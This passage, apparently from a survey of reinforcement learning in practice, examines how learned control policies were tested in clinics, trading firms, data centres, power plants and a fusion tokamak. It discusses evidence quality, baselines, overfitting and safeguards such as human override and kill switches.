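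The state was the last 20 seconds of *beta* activity, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger in Parkinson's disease. The action $a_t$ was a number from 0 (no stimulation) to 1 (the strength that the patient's clinicians had chosen). The reward at each step was

$$r_t = -0.3\,a_t - \mathbb{1}[\text{beta activity is above a threshold}]$$

The penalty is therefore 0.3 for full stimulation and 1 for a high beta reading. If only the next step is considered, full stimulation is better than none when it lowers the chance of a high reading by more than 30 percentage points. The policy could not exceed the clinicians' setting, because it had no action above 1.

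The researchers collected the first records by stimulating patients at random strengths between a safe minimum and the usual setting. Because the strengths were random, these records covered the whole range and were free of hidden confounding, unlike a hospital's existing charts.

The patients then came to the clinic about once a month. At each visit, the researchers tested two to four policies in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, with a session of ordinary stimulation between them. They added the new data to the patient's records and retrained the policies before the next visit. They also used a learned model to estimate which candidate policies would do best, so that they could test those in the limited clinic time. The process resembles DAgger, except that the records include rewards, so no expert has to label the right action.

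The learned policies used 20% to 55% less energy than ordinary stimulation, a statistically significant difference for every patient. Gao and colleagues found no significant difference in most other measures, including tremor, hand movement and the patients' own ratings. The reward used in training did not include tremor or the ratings, so they are a useful check that the policies hadn't merely learned to suppress beta activity.

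"No significant difference" is a weaker result than the insulin trial's, because Gao and colleagues didn't set a margin for how much worse the symptoms could get, and a small study can easily miss a real worsening. The learned policies ran for about 15 hours in total across the four patients. The energy saving is convincing over those hours, but people live with an implant for years.

The third trial on Frost and colleagues' list tested a less invasive treatment, a program that personalises rehabilitation after prostate surgery. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed the program and report a pilot feasibility study of it in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*. Standard care includes pelvic-floor exercises and bladder diaries, which many patients don't keep up. A badly timed exercise reminder does far less harm than a wrong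 dose of insulin, so researchers can let such a program try more options.

### Randomising many small decisions

When each decision carries little risk, researchers can run a *micro-randomised trial*, which randomises every decision instead of assigning each person to one group for the whole trial. An app might choose at random, five times a day, whether to suggest a walk, then count the person's steps over the next hour. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies of phone messages that encourage physical activity, with helping to establish the method.

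With 40 people and 30 days, that would produce 6,000 randomised decisions. The researchers know the exact probability behind each one, so they don't have to model anyone's reasons for acting. To estimate the effect of always sending a suggestion, they can give each message sent an importance weight of 1/0.5 = 2, compared with 40 for the severe patients on the standard dose in the invented hospital. The 6,000 decisions still provide less information than 6,000 people would, because one person's responses resemble one another.

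Micro-randomisation works best for measuring immediate effects. Because the weights multiply, evaluating a policy of sending every message for a week would require a weight of 2³⁵, or about 34 billion, and hardly any data would match the policy. To measure a policy's effect over months, researchers have to assign some people to follow it for months.

Zhao also points out that these studies often measure a short-term response that may not lead to better health. People may walk more after the first few messages and then start ignoring them. If they stop carrying the phone, the missing step count may mean that the messages have become a nuisance, so treating it as a neutral result would make the app look more effective than it is.

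A hospital can't choose every dose of a life-sustaining drug at random, but it might be able to randomise among doses that doctors already consider equally reasonable, much as Gao and colleagues did within their safe range. In the invented hospital, doctors might agree to this for mild cases, where both doses are common. They would have more reason to object for severe cases, where they chose the high dose 39 times out of 40.

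### From silent running to a controlled trial

Zhao orders the evidence for a health-care policy in steps. The previous sections described the early steps: defining the problem sensibly, checking what the records can support, estimating the policy's value, and testing how far that estimate depends on its assumptions. Next come prospective tests, in which the program deals with patients as they arrive, and then monitoring after release. Zhao argues that a program should require more evidence the more immediate and irreversible its actions are.

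A prospective test can begin with *silent running*. The program reads live data and produces recommendations, but nobody treating the patient sees them. This reveals practical faults that may not show up in old records. For example, a laboratory result might be stamped with the time the nurse drew the blood but reach the program two hours later. The hospital can also count how often the program's recommendations differ from the doctors' decisions and ask specialists to examine the largest differences. But silent running can't measure the effect of following the recommendations, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose.

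In the next stage, the program gives advice that a doctor can override, usually for a small number of patients. RL-DITR's later tests were of this kind. Such tests can reveal serious harm or a tool that is too awkward to use, but as the 16-patient trial showed, they can't separate the program's effect from what would have happened anyway.

Finding out which dose saves more severe patients takes a controlled trial. In the invented hospital, suppose the standard dose saves 80% of severe patients and the high dose saves 60%. A trial with about 80 severe patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hospital would see those 160 patients in less time than it took to collect its existing records of 400. Random assignment would also keep the patients who were sitting up and talking from biasing the comparison, because each group would have about the same proportion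 of them, whether or not anyone charted it.

Regulators also set requirements for these stages. In the United States, researchers generally need an exemption from the Food and Drug Administration before they test an experimental device that poses a serious risk to patients. Gao and colleagues had one, as well as approval from an ethics board at Duke University. The European Union's AI Act will add requirements for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Manufacturers will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override them and are aware of the tendency to trust automated advice too much.

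### Testing the doctor and the program together

Once doctors can reject a recommendation, patients no longer receive the program's policy. If doctors accept its advice in state $s$ with probability $q(s)$ and otherwise do what they would have done anyway, patients receive

$$\pi_{\text{joint}}(a \mid s) = q(s)\,\pi_{\text{program}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-q(s)\big)\,\pi_{\text{doctor}}(a \mid s)$$

Suppose the invented hospital introduced the greedy policy, which recommends the standard dose for everyone. If the recorded survival rates were correct and doctors always followed the policy, 86.0% of patients would survive. But if doctors followed it for all mild cases and gave half the severe ones the high dose instead, 82.0% would survive. The retrospective estimate of 86.0% would not apply, because it assumes that every patient gets the recommended dose.

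The formula is also simpler than real behaviour. Doctors may accept a recommendation late, change it slightly or reject it for a reason that isn't in the chart. Comparing patients by whether their doctors accepted the advice is therefore confounded in the same way as the comparison in OVISS. Ying and colleagues avoided this by comparing patients by assigned group, whatever their doctors then decided.

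In that trial, doctors adopted 752 of the program's 760 recommendations, so the result is close to a test of the program's own doses. The eight rejections may still have mattered. If they were the most dangerous doses, the program would have looked worse without a specialist watching. A very high adoption rate can also mean that doctors have stopped checking. A hospital could test for this by giving its doctors invented cases with some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many they catch.

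The results may depend on who checks the program's doses. Both insulin programs ran on wards with diabetes specialists, but hospitals without specialists have the most to gain. A junior doctor on a general ward may accept a dose that a specialist would have questioned. The program and the junior doctor would then form a different joint policy, which needs its own test.

Even a successful trial covers only the patients, staff and equipment involved at the time. Zhao recommends that hospitals keep monitoring doses, outcomes and overrides after release, both overall and for particular patient groups, and that they review the system or return to the previous one after a large change.

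The program also changes the records that its developers will use for the next version. If doctors follow 99% of its recommendations, the new charts will contain almost no data on other doses, so the developers could miss a better one. A hospital could keep collecting some of this data by continuing to randomise between doses when its doctors see no reason to prefer one.

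## Finance: backtests and live trading

A trading firm can experiment more freely than a hospital, because a small, badly placed order loses little money. It also has far more data. An exchange may record thousands of orders for a single stock in an hour, with the exact price of every trade.

If a firm's order is too small for anyone to notice, prices would have moved the same way whatever the firm did. A program can then replay the day's market records and work out the result of every order the firm might have sent, so coverage and confounding matter much less than in medicine.

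A large order changes prices, an effect called *price impact*. Past market records don't include other traders' reactions to orders that weren't placed, so anyone who runs a *backtest*, a test of a trading policy on past data, has to make assumptions about those reactions.

### What a replay leaves out

Suppose a firm wants to buy 4,000 shares, and sellers are offering 1,000 shares each at $10.00, $10.01, $10.02 and $10.03. Buying everything at once costs $40,060. The firm could instead buy 1,000 shares a minute for four minutes. Nobody bought on the recorded day, so the record shows the same four offers each minute.

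| Minute | Replay restores the recorded offers | No new sellers arrive | Remaining sellers also raise prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 2 | $10.00 | $10.01 | $10.02 |
| 3 | $10.00 | $10.02 | $10.04 |
| 4 | $10.00 | $10.03 | $10.06 |
| Total cost | $40,000 | $40,060 | $40,120 |

If a replay restores the offers every minute, the firm can buy the same cheap shares four times, so splitting the order seems to save $60. In live trading, splitting saves nothing if no new sellers arrive. If the remaining sellers notice the buying and raise their prices by a cent after each purchase, splitting costs $60 more than buying at once. A program trained on the replay would appear to perform better than it does and could also learn the wrong policy.

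The replay could be accurate for a firm that wanted only 250 shares a minute, because the firm would pay $10.00 for all of them even if no new sellers arrived.

### Executing an order

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns (2006) used records of orders for Amazon, NVIDIA and Qualcomm shares to train a program to trade 5,000 or 10,000 shares within two or eight minutes. For a sale, the state was the time and the number of shares left, sometimes with market data such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. The action was the price at which to offer all the remaining shares, which the program could revise several times. At the deadline, it sold whatever was left at the prices buyers were offering. The reward was the money received, compared with the shares' value at the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices at the start.

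The program learns backwards from the deadline. It has no choice there, so it can calculate the cost of having any given number of shares left. It then finds the best price one step earlier, and so on back to the start. For each state $x$ and action $a$, it keeps an average cost $c(x,a)$. After $n$ earlier observations, it updates the average to

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,c(x,a) + \frac{1}{n+1}\Big[c_{\text{now}} + \min_{a'} c(y,a')\Big]$$

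where $c_{\text{now}}$ is the immediate cost and $y$ is the next state. This is Q-learning with costs in place of rewards.

The program was trained as if its orders didn't affect the market, as in the replay that restores the offers. It could therefore use each interval of the record many times, once for every combination of time left and shares left. A year of data gave about 45,000 two-minute episodes.

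Nevmyvaka and colleagues tested the policies on a further six months of data, comparing them with a strategy that set a single well-chosen price and waited until the deadline. The learned policies cut trading costs by 27% to 36% using only the time and shares left, and adding three facts about the market cut the remaining cost by 13%. The paper reports a total saving of 50% or more, but these averages combine to at most 44%, so the higher figure presumably describes the more favourable cases.

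The imbalance between buying and selling orders predicted costs well, but using it to set prices reduced them by only 0.1%, because the best price to offer was the same whatever the imbalance. Outside trading too, information that helps predict an outcome may not help in choosing an action.

The test was stricter than the training because the simulator kept the effects of the program's own trades in the order book. The good results therefore suggest that the simplified training did little harm for orders of this size. But the simulator replayed other traders' recorded orders unchanged, so those traders could not react to the program. The test also left out fees and delays.

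More recent simulations include traders who react. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, Cheridito and Weiss (2025) trained a program to divide its shares between orders that trade immediately and orders that wait for a given price. The program beat standard strategies in simulated markets where some traders responded to imbalances and another was trying to buy or sell a large position. This tests the program against the reactions that a replay lacks, but only as the researchers programmed them.

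### Inferring an investor's goals

Price impact matters less to someone saving for retirement, but it is harder to say what reward that person wants. Dixon and Halperin (2020), in *G-Learner and GIRL*, treat the problem as one of reaching a target. The state is the amount of money in each asset, and the action $\mathbf{u}$ is the amount to add to or take from each. The reward for each quarter is

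$$-\sum_n u_n \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P - V)^2\big] \;-\; \mathbf{u}^{\top}\Omega\,\mathbf{u}$$

The first term is the cash the saver pays in. The second penalises the difference between the portfolio's value next quarter, $V$, and a target $\hat P$. The third approximates trading costs. The target is a weighted average, with weight $1-\rho$ on a fixed benchmark and $\rho$ on the portfolio's current value multiplied by a growth factor $\eta$.

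G-Learner finds a policy for a known reward. It starts from a reference policy and shifts towards trades with higher expected rewards, subject to a penalty for moving too far from the reference. With this reward and a Gaussian reference policy, G-Learner can do most of its calculations algebraically and trains on 100 assets in seconds.

GIRL infers an investor's reward settings from recorded trades by searching for the settings under which those trades were most likely. Dixon and Halperin tested it on trades made by G-Learner, not human investors, in a simulated market of 99 stocks and a bond over 30 quarters.

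| Setting | True value | GIRL's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the current portfolio, $\rho$ | 0.4 | 0.406 |
| Penalty for missing the target, $\lambda$ | 0.001 | 0.000987 |
| Growth factor, $\eta$ | 1.01 | 1.0912 |
| Trading cost, $\omega$ | 0.15 | 0.149 |

Dixon and Halperin consider the estimates close, but the growth factor applies every quarter, so small differences compound. A factor of 1.01 means a target of about 4% growth a year, and 1.0912 means about 42%. The two sets of values produced similar returns, but an adviser who took the estimated growth factor as the client's goal would be badly wrong.

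*Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization with a Financial Goal* (2025) repeated the exercise with different settings. GIRL estimated $\lambda$ at 0.0012 instead of 0.002 and $\eta$ at 1.5 instead of 1.3, but the returns were again almost the same. As with the invented doctors, different rewards can fit the same behaviour. The tests were easier than real use because GIRL was given the form of the reward and the returns the "investor" expected.

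The target itself can produce strange advice. In one simulated plan that started with $1,000, G-Learner set contributions totaling about $18,000 over seven and a half years. Dixon and Halperin did not cap contributions in that run, but they explain how to add the cap a real saver would need.

In *Robo-Advising*, Wang and Yu (2021) of the investment company Vanguard inferred risk preferences and expected returns from real allocation data, then used the expected returns to plan investments. They report that their method consistently beat the S&P 500 index from April 2016 to February 2021. That comparison doesn't test whether the inferred preferences were right, because a cautious investor may willingly accept lower returns.

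Another approach is to predict managers' decisions without specifying their goals. *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions* (Scholl and Calinescu, 2025) trained a model on the holdings of 1,436 US mutual funds to generate the portfolio a fund would choose, given its previous holdings and the characteristics of the available stocks. This avoids the ambiguity of rewards, but the model will learn managers' poor decisions along with their good ones.

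Dixon and Halperin suggest that GIRL could be used to imitate the best investors, and the learned strategy offered to everyone else, but identifying those investors is difficult.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Traders often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility of the returns. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of zero, but an estimate of the annual ratio from $T$ years of data has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.45 for five years. The table shows the highest estimated ratio to expect from a given number of independent, worthless strategies.

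| Strategies tried | Best ratio over one year | Best ratio over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

If none of 1,436 fund managers had any skill and their results were independent, the best Sharpe ratio among them over five years would still be about 1.5. Many investors would be impressed by a ratio above 1. A program that imitated the top manager would be copying luck. A developer who reports only the best of 100 backtests makes the same mistake, because that result may also be luck.

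The *deflated Sharpe ratio* corrects for this by comparing the result with the best ratio that chance should produce, instead of with zero. For returns that follow a normal distribution, it is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\widehat{SR} - SR_0}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

where $\widehat{SR}$ is the strategy's measured ratio, $SR_0$ is the best ratio expected from the same number of worthless strategies, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Suppose the best of 100 strategies has a five-year ratio of 1.3. An ordinary test that ignored the other 99 would give 99.8% confidence that the strategy is better than worthless. The deflated figure is about 65%. The full formula also allows for returns with rare, large losses.

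The count of strategies tried must include those that developers abandoned, as with a hospital's candidate policies. It should also allow for overlap, since 100 variants of one strategy may amount to only ten independent attempts.

The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures how well the selection procedure works. A developer divides the record into, say, 16 blocks, uses eight to choose the best strategy, and checks how that strategy ranks on the other eight. The developer repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing the eight blocks. The measure is the share of these splits in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the unused blocks. If all the strategies are worthless, it will be about 50%.

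A test on new data avoids the selection problem, but it takes a long time. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need about 31 years of new returns for an 80% chance of showing that it has any value, and markets can change a lot in that time.

### Hedging with a limit on large losses

A bank that sells a call option on a share must pay the buyer if the share price ends above an agreed level. To offset this risk, the bank buys some of the shares. An option's *delta* is the change in its value when the share price rises by $1, and delta hedging means holding that number of shares and adjusting the holding as delta changes. The textbook version assumes the bank can trade continuously at no cost.

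Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to hedge under more realistic conditions. The state contains market information and the bank's current holdings, and the action is the new set of holdings, $\delta_k$. At the end, the bank's profit is

$$p_0 - Z + \sum_k \delta_k\,(S_{k+1} - S_k) - C$$

where $p_0$ is the price it charged for the option, $Z$ is what it pays the buyer, $S_k$ holds the prices of the shares and other hedging instruments on day $k$, and $C$ is the cost of trading. The program minimises the average loss in the worst cases, the tail-risk measure described earlier.

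The main test used a simulated market with changing volatility, 30 trading days and no trading costs. When trained to reduce the average loss in the worst half of cases, the program hedged much like a textbook strategy for that market. When trained on only the worst 1%, it had smaller extreme losses but a worse average result. The bank would then have to charge 3.49 for the option, compared with 1.94 for the less cautious version. Buehler and colleagues could compare the program with a known good answer because they chose how prices moved. The test shows that the program can find that answer, but gives no evidence that real prices move the same way.

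In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to manage the risk from a changing set of options bought and sold by simulated clients. They used real S&P 500 prices, from 1996 to 2017 for training and from 2018 to August 2023 for testing. Each day, the program chose how much of the options' total delta to hedge, based on that delta and the index level. The reward was the daily change in value after trading costs, and they trained the program to reduce the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

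That average loss was 77.7 with the program and 80.2 with delta hedging, a reduction of 3.1%. The program's loss was 8.9% lower than delta hedging's in volatile, falling markets, but 7% to 10% higher in rising ones. The program had learned to leave the bank in a position that gains when the index falls, so part of its advantage was a bet on market direction. The test period included the crash of 2020 and the decline of 2022, which would favour such a bet.

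The program trained on real data also did better than versions trained in simulators. A version trained in the simplest simulator, with constant volatility, didn't beat delta hedging, and a version trained with changing volatility achieved only part of the improvement. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still argues for training in simulators, because real data are scarce. Chen and colleagues' own test shows this scarcity, since it covers only about 36 separate 40-day periods. The worst 5% of results therefore probably come from a few market episodes, however many random client orders the researchers add.

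### When the market changes

A *market regime* is a period in which prices behave consistently. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (Zernikov, 2026) shows what can happen when the regime changes. For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained a program on earlier years and used the year just before the test to choose a version. The program held a call option on the S&P 500 and hedged it by selling the index short, which earns money when the index falls. The state described the option, its implied volatility (the volatility its price suggests) and the current hedge. The action was the size of the new hedge, and the reward penalised daily losses.

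The program's hedge was usually smaller than the textbook formula's. Suppose an option has a delta of 0.5 and the index falls by 10 points. The formula predicts that the option will lose 5. But a falling index usually raises expected volatility, which makes options more valuable, so the actual loss might be 4. A hedge of 0.4 offsets that loss exactly, while the textbook hedge of 0.5 gains 5, which is 1 more than the option lost. If expected volatility doesn't rise, the option loses 5 and the smaller hedge leaves a net loss of 1.

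The smaller hedge often improved results, but the program did worse on bad days in 2022. In 2023, the link between the index and volatility was unusually weak, and the smaller hedge made results more variable. Zernikov also turned the policies into short formulas, which kept much of the benefit but failed in the same conditions. A risk manager could at least read such a formula and ask what would happen if volatility stopped responding to the index. The backtest assumed no trading costs, so the benefit after costs is less certain.

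Corrections for overfitting only rearrange the historical data, so they can't reveal a market regime that never occurs in it. Chen and colleagues' training data include the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, but nothing like the high inflation of the 1970s. A firm can invent such conditions for a stress test, but it then has to decide how prices would behave.

### Live trading

Banks have used learned execution programs on real orders. JPMorgan and Royal Bank of Canada have described their respective systems, LOXM and Aiden, as using reinforcement learning. Live use shows that a program can run in a real market, but outsiders can't verify any claimed savings unless they can see which orders the firm compared. If traders give the program the easy orders and handle the difficult ones themselves, the program will look good for the same reason the standard dose did in the invented hospital.

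A firm can avoid this by assigning comparable orders at random to the new program and the old one. Suppose order costs have a standard deviation of 50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), and the new program saves one basis point on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the saving, the firm would need about 39,000 orders for each program. A large broker could collect that many, and clients would risk little if both programs were already acceptable.

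The comparison should begin with small orders, which can reveal delays, technical faults and orders that were filled in the backtest but not in the market. Good results with small orders may not carry over to larger ones. By a common rule of thumb, price impact grows with the square root of an order's size, so an order 100 times as large moves the price ten times as far. The firm should therefore increase order size in steps and compare the actual cost with the predicted cost at each step.

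Limits on orders and positions restrict the damage from wrong predictions. Buehler and colleagues apply such a limit during training by scaling down any trade that exceeds it. If the limit is 1,000 units and the program tries to trade 4,000, every part of the trade shrinks to a quarter of its size. The program can then learn to start building large positions early. If the firm added the limit only after training, the program might rely on trades it could no longer make.

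A limit on average losses in the worst cases suits a hedging program, but the firm can estimate those losses only from a few past crises. A separate limit on actual losses can stop trading without such an estimate, although a sudden price move may push losses past the limit before anyone can sell.

A *kill switch* cancels a program's open orders and prevents new ones. If the program was executing an order, a person can then finish it. A hedging program is harder to stop safely because the bank still holds the options and their risk keeps changing. Its kill switch should therefore switch to a simpler method, such as delta hedging.

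### Trading rules and model-risk guidance

The law requires some of these safeguards. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange and block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear to be mistakes. European Union rules require firms to test trading algorithms before use, set limits on their orders and positions, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders immediately.

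On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the US guidance on checking banks' models since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

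The new guidance recommends that independent experts examine a model's assumptions, compare its output with real outcomes (including through backtests), and monitor it as markets change. Banks should generally do this before first using the model. If they urgently need it sooner, they should consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance covers conventional statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative and "agentic" AI. A program that recommends a hedge to a trader seems to fall within its scope. A program that places its own orders might count as agentic and be excluded, but under the guidance, banks should still choose suitable controls for systems it doesn't cover. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a July briefing from the consultancy CRA, reports that the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic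 systems.

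## Industry: field tests on running plants and robots

A plant usually has a conventional controller that already works, so engineers can let a learned policy run the equipment for an afternoon and switch back if the temperature climbs. But a bad setting can still overheat a server room or shut down a boiler. Developers therefore have to train a fairly good policy before the test begins, mostly from old operating records.

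Those records tend to cover few settings, because a rule-based controller does the same thing whenever the same conditions occur. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, which reports a project by DeepMind, Google and the building-services company Trane to control the chillers at two large sites. The team had less than a year of records from the existing controller, and many settings never changed in them. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use well without using the settings at all. Such a network is useless for choosing settings, but an ordinary test on records held back from training doesn't reveal this, because the settings don't change in those records either.

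The researchers caught the fault by changing one input to the model at a time, for example raising the chilled water temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit. They compared the resulting change in predicted energy use with what cooling engineers expected. Any plant with knowledgeable engineers could do this before letting a policy control the equipment.

Equipment also changes with age. Over months, minerals and dirt build up in a chiller's heat exchangers and lower its efficiency, which a cleaning restores at once. Temperature readings drift, then jump when someone recalibrates the sensors. A policy trained on last year's records may no longer fit the plant, so developers have to keep retraining it.

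### From controller logs to a running data centre

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on logs and put it into continuous operation without using a simulator. They tested it in two rooms of a large commercial data centre in China, whose servers run a video-sharing website. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units that blow air past pipes of cold water. Normally each unit has its own PID controller, which adjusts a setting according to the size, duration and trend of the gap between a measurement and its target. To prevent overheating, operators tune these controllers cautiously, which wastes energy.

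The logs covered 20 months in Room A and 15 in Room B, with a record every five minutes. That gave about 180,000 and 140,000 records, each with more than 100 measurements and settings. The policy had to choose a fan speed $f_m$ and a valve opening $o_m$ for each unit $m$. Its reward was

$$r_0 - \beta_1\sum_m f_m^3 - \beta_2\sum_n \ln\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho}\right) - \beta_3\sum_m o_m - \dots$$

where $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive, $T_n$ is the air temperature at sensor $n$ in the aisles that supply the servers, and $\rho$ is the temperature limit. The omitted term penalises warm air leaving the cooling units in the same way. Fan power grows with the cube of speed, so slowing a fan by 10% saves 27% of its power. Before weighting, the temperature penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 3.05 at three degrees above it. The policy thus has a reason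 to keep a margin, but nothing in the reward forbids it to exceed the limit.

The work then went through four stages:

1. The researchers trained a model of how the room's temperatures respond to the cooling units. They built the room's layout into the network by linking each sensor to its neighbours and to the units that affect it. One part of the model predicts the next change and another predicts the same change in reverse, and training penalises any mismatch. Heat doesn't flow backwards by itself, but the two parts should still describe the same step.
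2. They trained $Q$ on the model's compressed description of the room, then trained a policy to make $Q$ large. Two penalties restrained the policy, one for departing from the recorded settings and one for settings where the forward and reverse predictions disagreed. The second resembles the uncertainty penalties of other methods that use a learned model.
3. They compared candidate policies with off-policy evaluation and open-loop checks, in which engineers inspect a policy's commands without sending them to the equipment.
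4. The operator let the chosen policy control four units in each room, later six and finally all of them. The other units stayed on PID control. The software averaged each command with the previous four, so no single odd output could swing a fan.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in 2024, and the cold aisles stayed below their 25°C limit. The table shows the cooling units' energy as a percentage of the servers' energy in the main comparison.

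| Units under the policy | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–6 May | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| Four | 7–9 May | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| Six | 23–29 September | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| All | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.4% | 4.9% |

Zhan and colleagues report this as an improvement of 14% to 21%. The figures for four units are the most convincing in the table because they come from adjacent days with similar server loads. They are also physically plausible. If Room A's 11 units drew equal power, the four controlled by the policy must have cut their power use by nearly half, which requires slowing their fans by only about a fifth.

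The autumn figures use the same two days in May as their baseline, so a seasonal change, such as colder supply water, could explain part of the difference. Other tests partly rule this out. When the policy took over all the units, the ratio fell even though server load and water temperature held steady. In Room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks in June, and the PID controllers ran them for the next two. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

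The 14% to 21% saving applies only to the units inside the room. When the policy controlled every unit, the saving equaled about 1% of the servers' consumption. The policy also slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could shift work to the chillers elsewhere in the building. The researchers saw no clear change in pump speed or water temperature, but these are only indirect signs of the chillers' consumption.

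Four of the paper's authors worked for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research and supported the tests. That doesn't make the meter readings wrong, but the result would be stronger if an outside team chose the comparison days.

The operator would not allow tests of rival methods on live servers, so the researchers built a test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method controlled the cooling unit for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter temperature limit of 22°C. The new method stayed within the limit, but conservative Q-learning did not.

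### Weather, load and the choice of baseline

Suppose a cooling plant draws 150 kilowatts on hot days and 100 on cool ones, whichever controller runs it. The old controller runs for two weeks with ten hot days, and the new one for two weeks with four. Average power use falls from 136 kilowatts to 114, so the new controller appears to save 16%. Weather alone can therefore produce a saving as large as those reported in these papers.

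Luo and colleagues designed their trials to prevent this. The learned policy and Trane's controller alternated daily for three months at each site. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover because the previous controller's actions still affected the building. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The policy used 9% less energy at a university campus and 13% less at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

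This trial has the strongest design of the energy tests here, but the savings may not hold all year. They were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment runs near full capacity and there is little to optimise. All the authors worked for the three companies behind the system. However, the old controller was tuned before the trial, so the policy was compared with a better controller than most buildings have.

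The policy also learned from data it collected while running. Every five minutes it evaluated 100,000 combinations of settings and dropped those that broke a fixed limit or seemed likely to break a limit on sensor readings. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after allowing for uncertainty, but occasionally it explored instead. The researchers retrained its networks every day and came to prefer the data it generated to the old controller's logs. It learned slowly because it gained only about 300 records a day, but these included settings that the logs didn't contain.

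*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the two trials as field experiments rather than a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues say their own algorithm is similar to the one Google used. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a more cautious approach, in which the company trained its cooling policy in a simulator because learning on the live system could breach service requirements or safe temperatures.

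The evidence is weaker for an older system used in coal-fired power stations. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy on one to two years of records, leaving out older ones because the equipment had since deteriorated. Operators at four plants in China read the system's advice on a screen and adjusted the valves themselves. The published test, at one of these plants, compared combustion efficiency before and after operators began to follow the advice, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The largest increases at three levels of output were 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%.

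Those gains would matter if they lasted, since half a percent can save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But efficiency fluctuates, and the highest reading in an hour will normally be above the first. If readings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the best of 60 independent readings would be about 0.46 points above the average. There were other signs of better combustion, such as less unburnt carbon in the ash. Analysing an hour of ordinary operation in the same way would have shown how much of the increase to discount.

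Newer work hasn't closed this gap. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* concludes that evidence from deployment lags behind the algorithms, and that researchers rarely connect accurate predictions to energy savings. The saving predicted for the research factory's heating network, described at the start, did not appear in the real test.

### Keeping a fusion plasma stable

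Heating the plasma in a tokamak raises its pressure, which fusion requires, but can also set off a *tearing instability*. This breaks the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma and may end the experiment within a fraction of a second. Computing the risk from physics takes too long during an experiment, so Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a policy in a model learned from past experiments on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego (*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*).

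The model predicts the pressure $\beta_N$ and the likelihood of tearing $T$ 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy sets the total power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma, and its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With the threshold $k$ at 0.5, the policy earns 2 points for a pressure of 2 when the predicted likelihood is 0.49 and loses 0.01 points when it is 0.51. The policy therefore raises the pressure until the predicted likelihood is just below the threshold. The main comparison consists of five plasma experiments, or *shots*.

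| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Conventional, pressure target 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional, pressure target 2.3 | Instability at 2.6 seconds, plasma lost at 3.1 |
| Learned, $k=0.2$ | Large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| Learned, $k=0.5$ | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, $k=0.7$ | Stable to the planned end |

The policy with the most cautious threshold failed. It predicted the instability about 300 milliseconds ahead and commanded a cut in heating, but the beams were already at a minimum power that the engineers had fixed in advance to keep the plasma from dropping into a less efficient state. The engineers hadn't included this minimum in training, so the policy had learned to rely on a reduction that it couldn't make.

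Five shots are too few to show how often the method works, and Seo and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also report that in the shot with a threshold of 0.5, the predicted likelihood of tearing stayed just below that value. That estimate comes from the kind of model the policy trained in, so it is weaker evidence than the plasma's survival.

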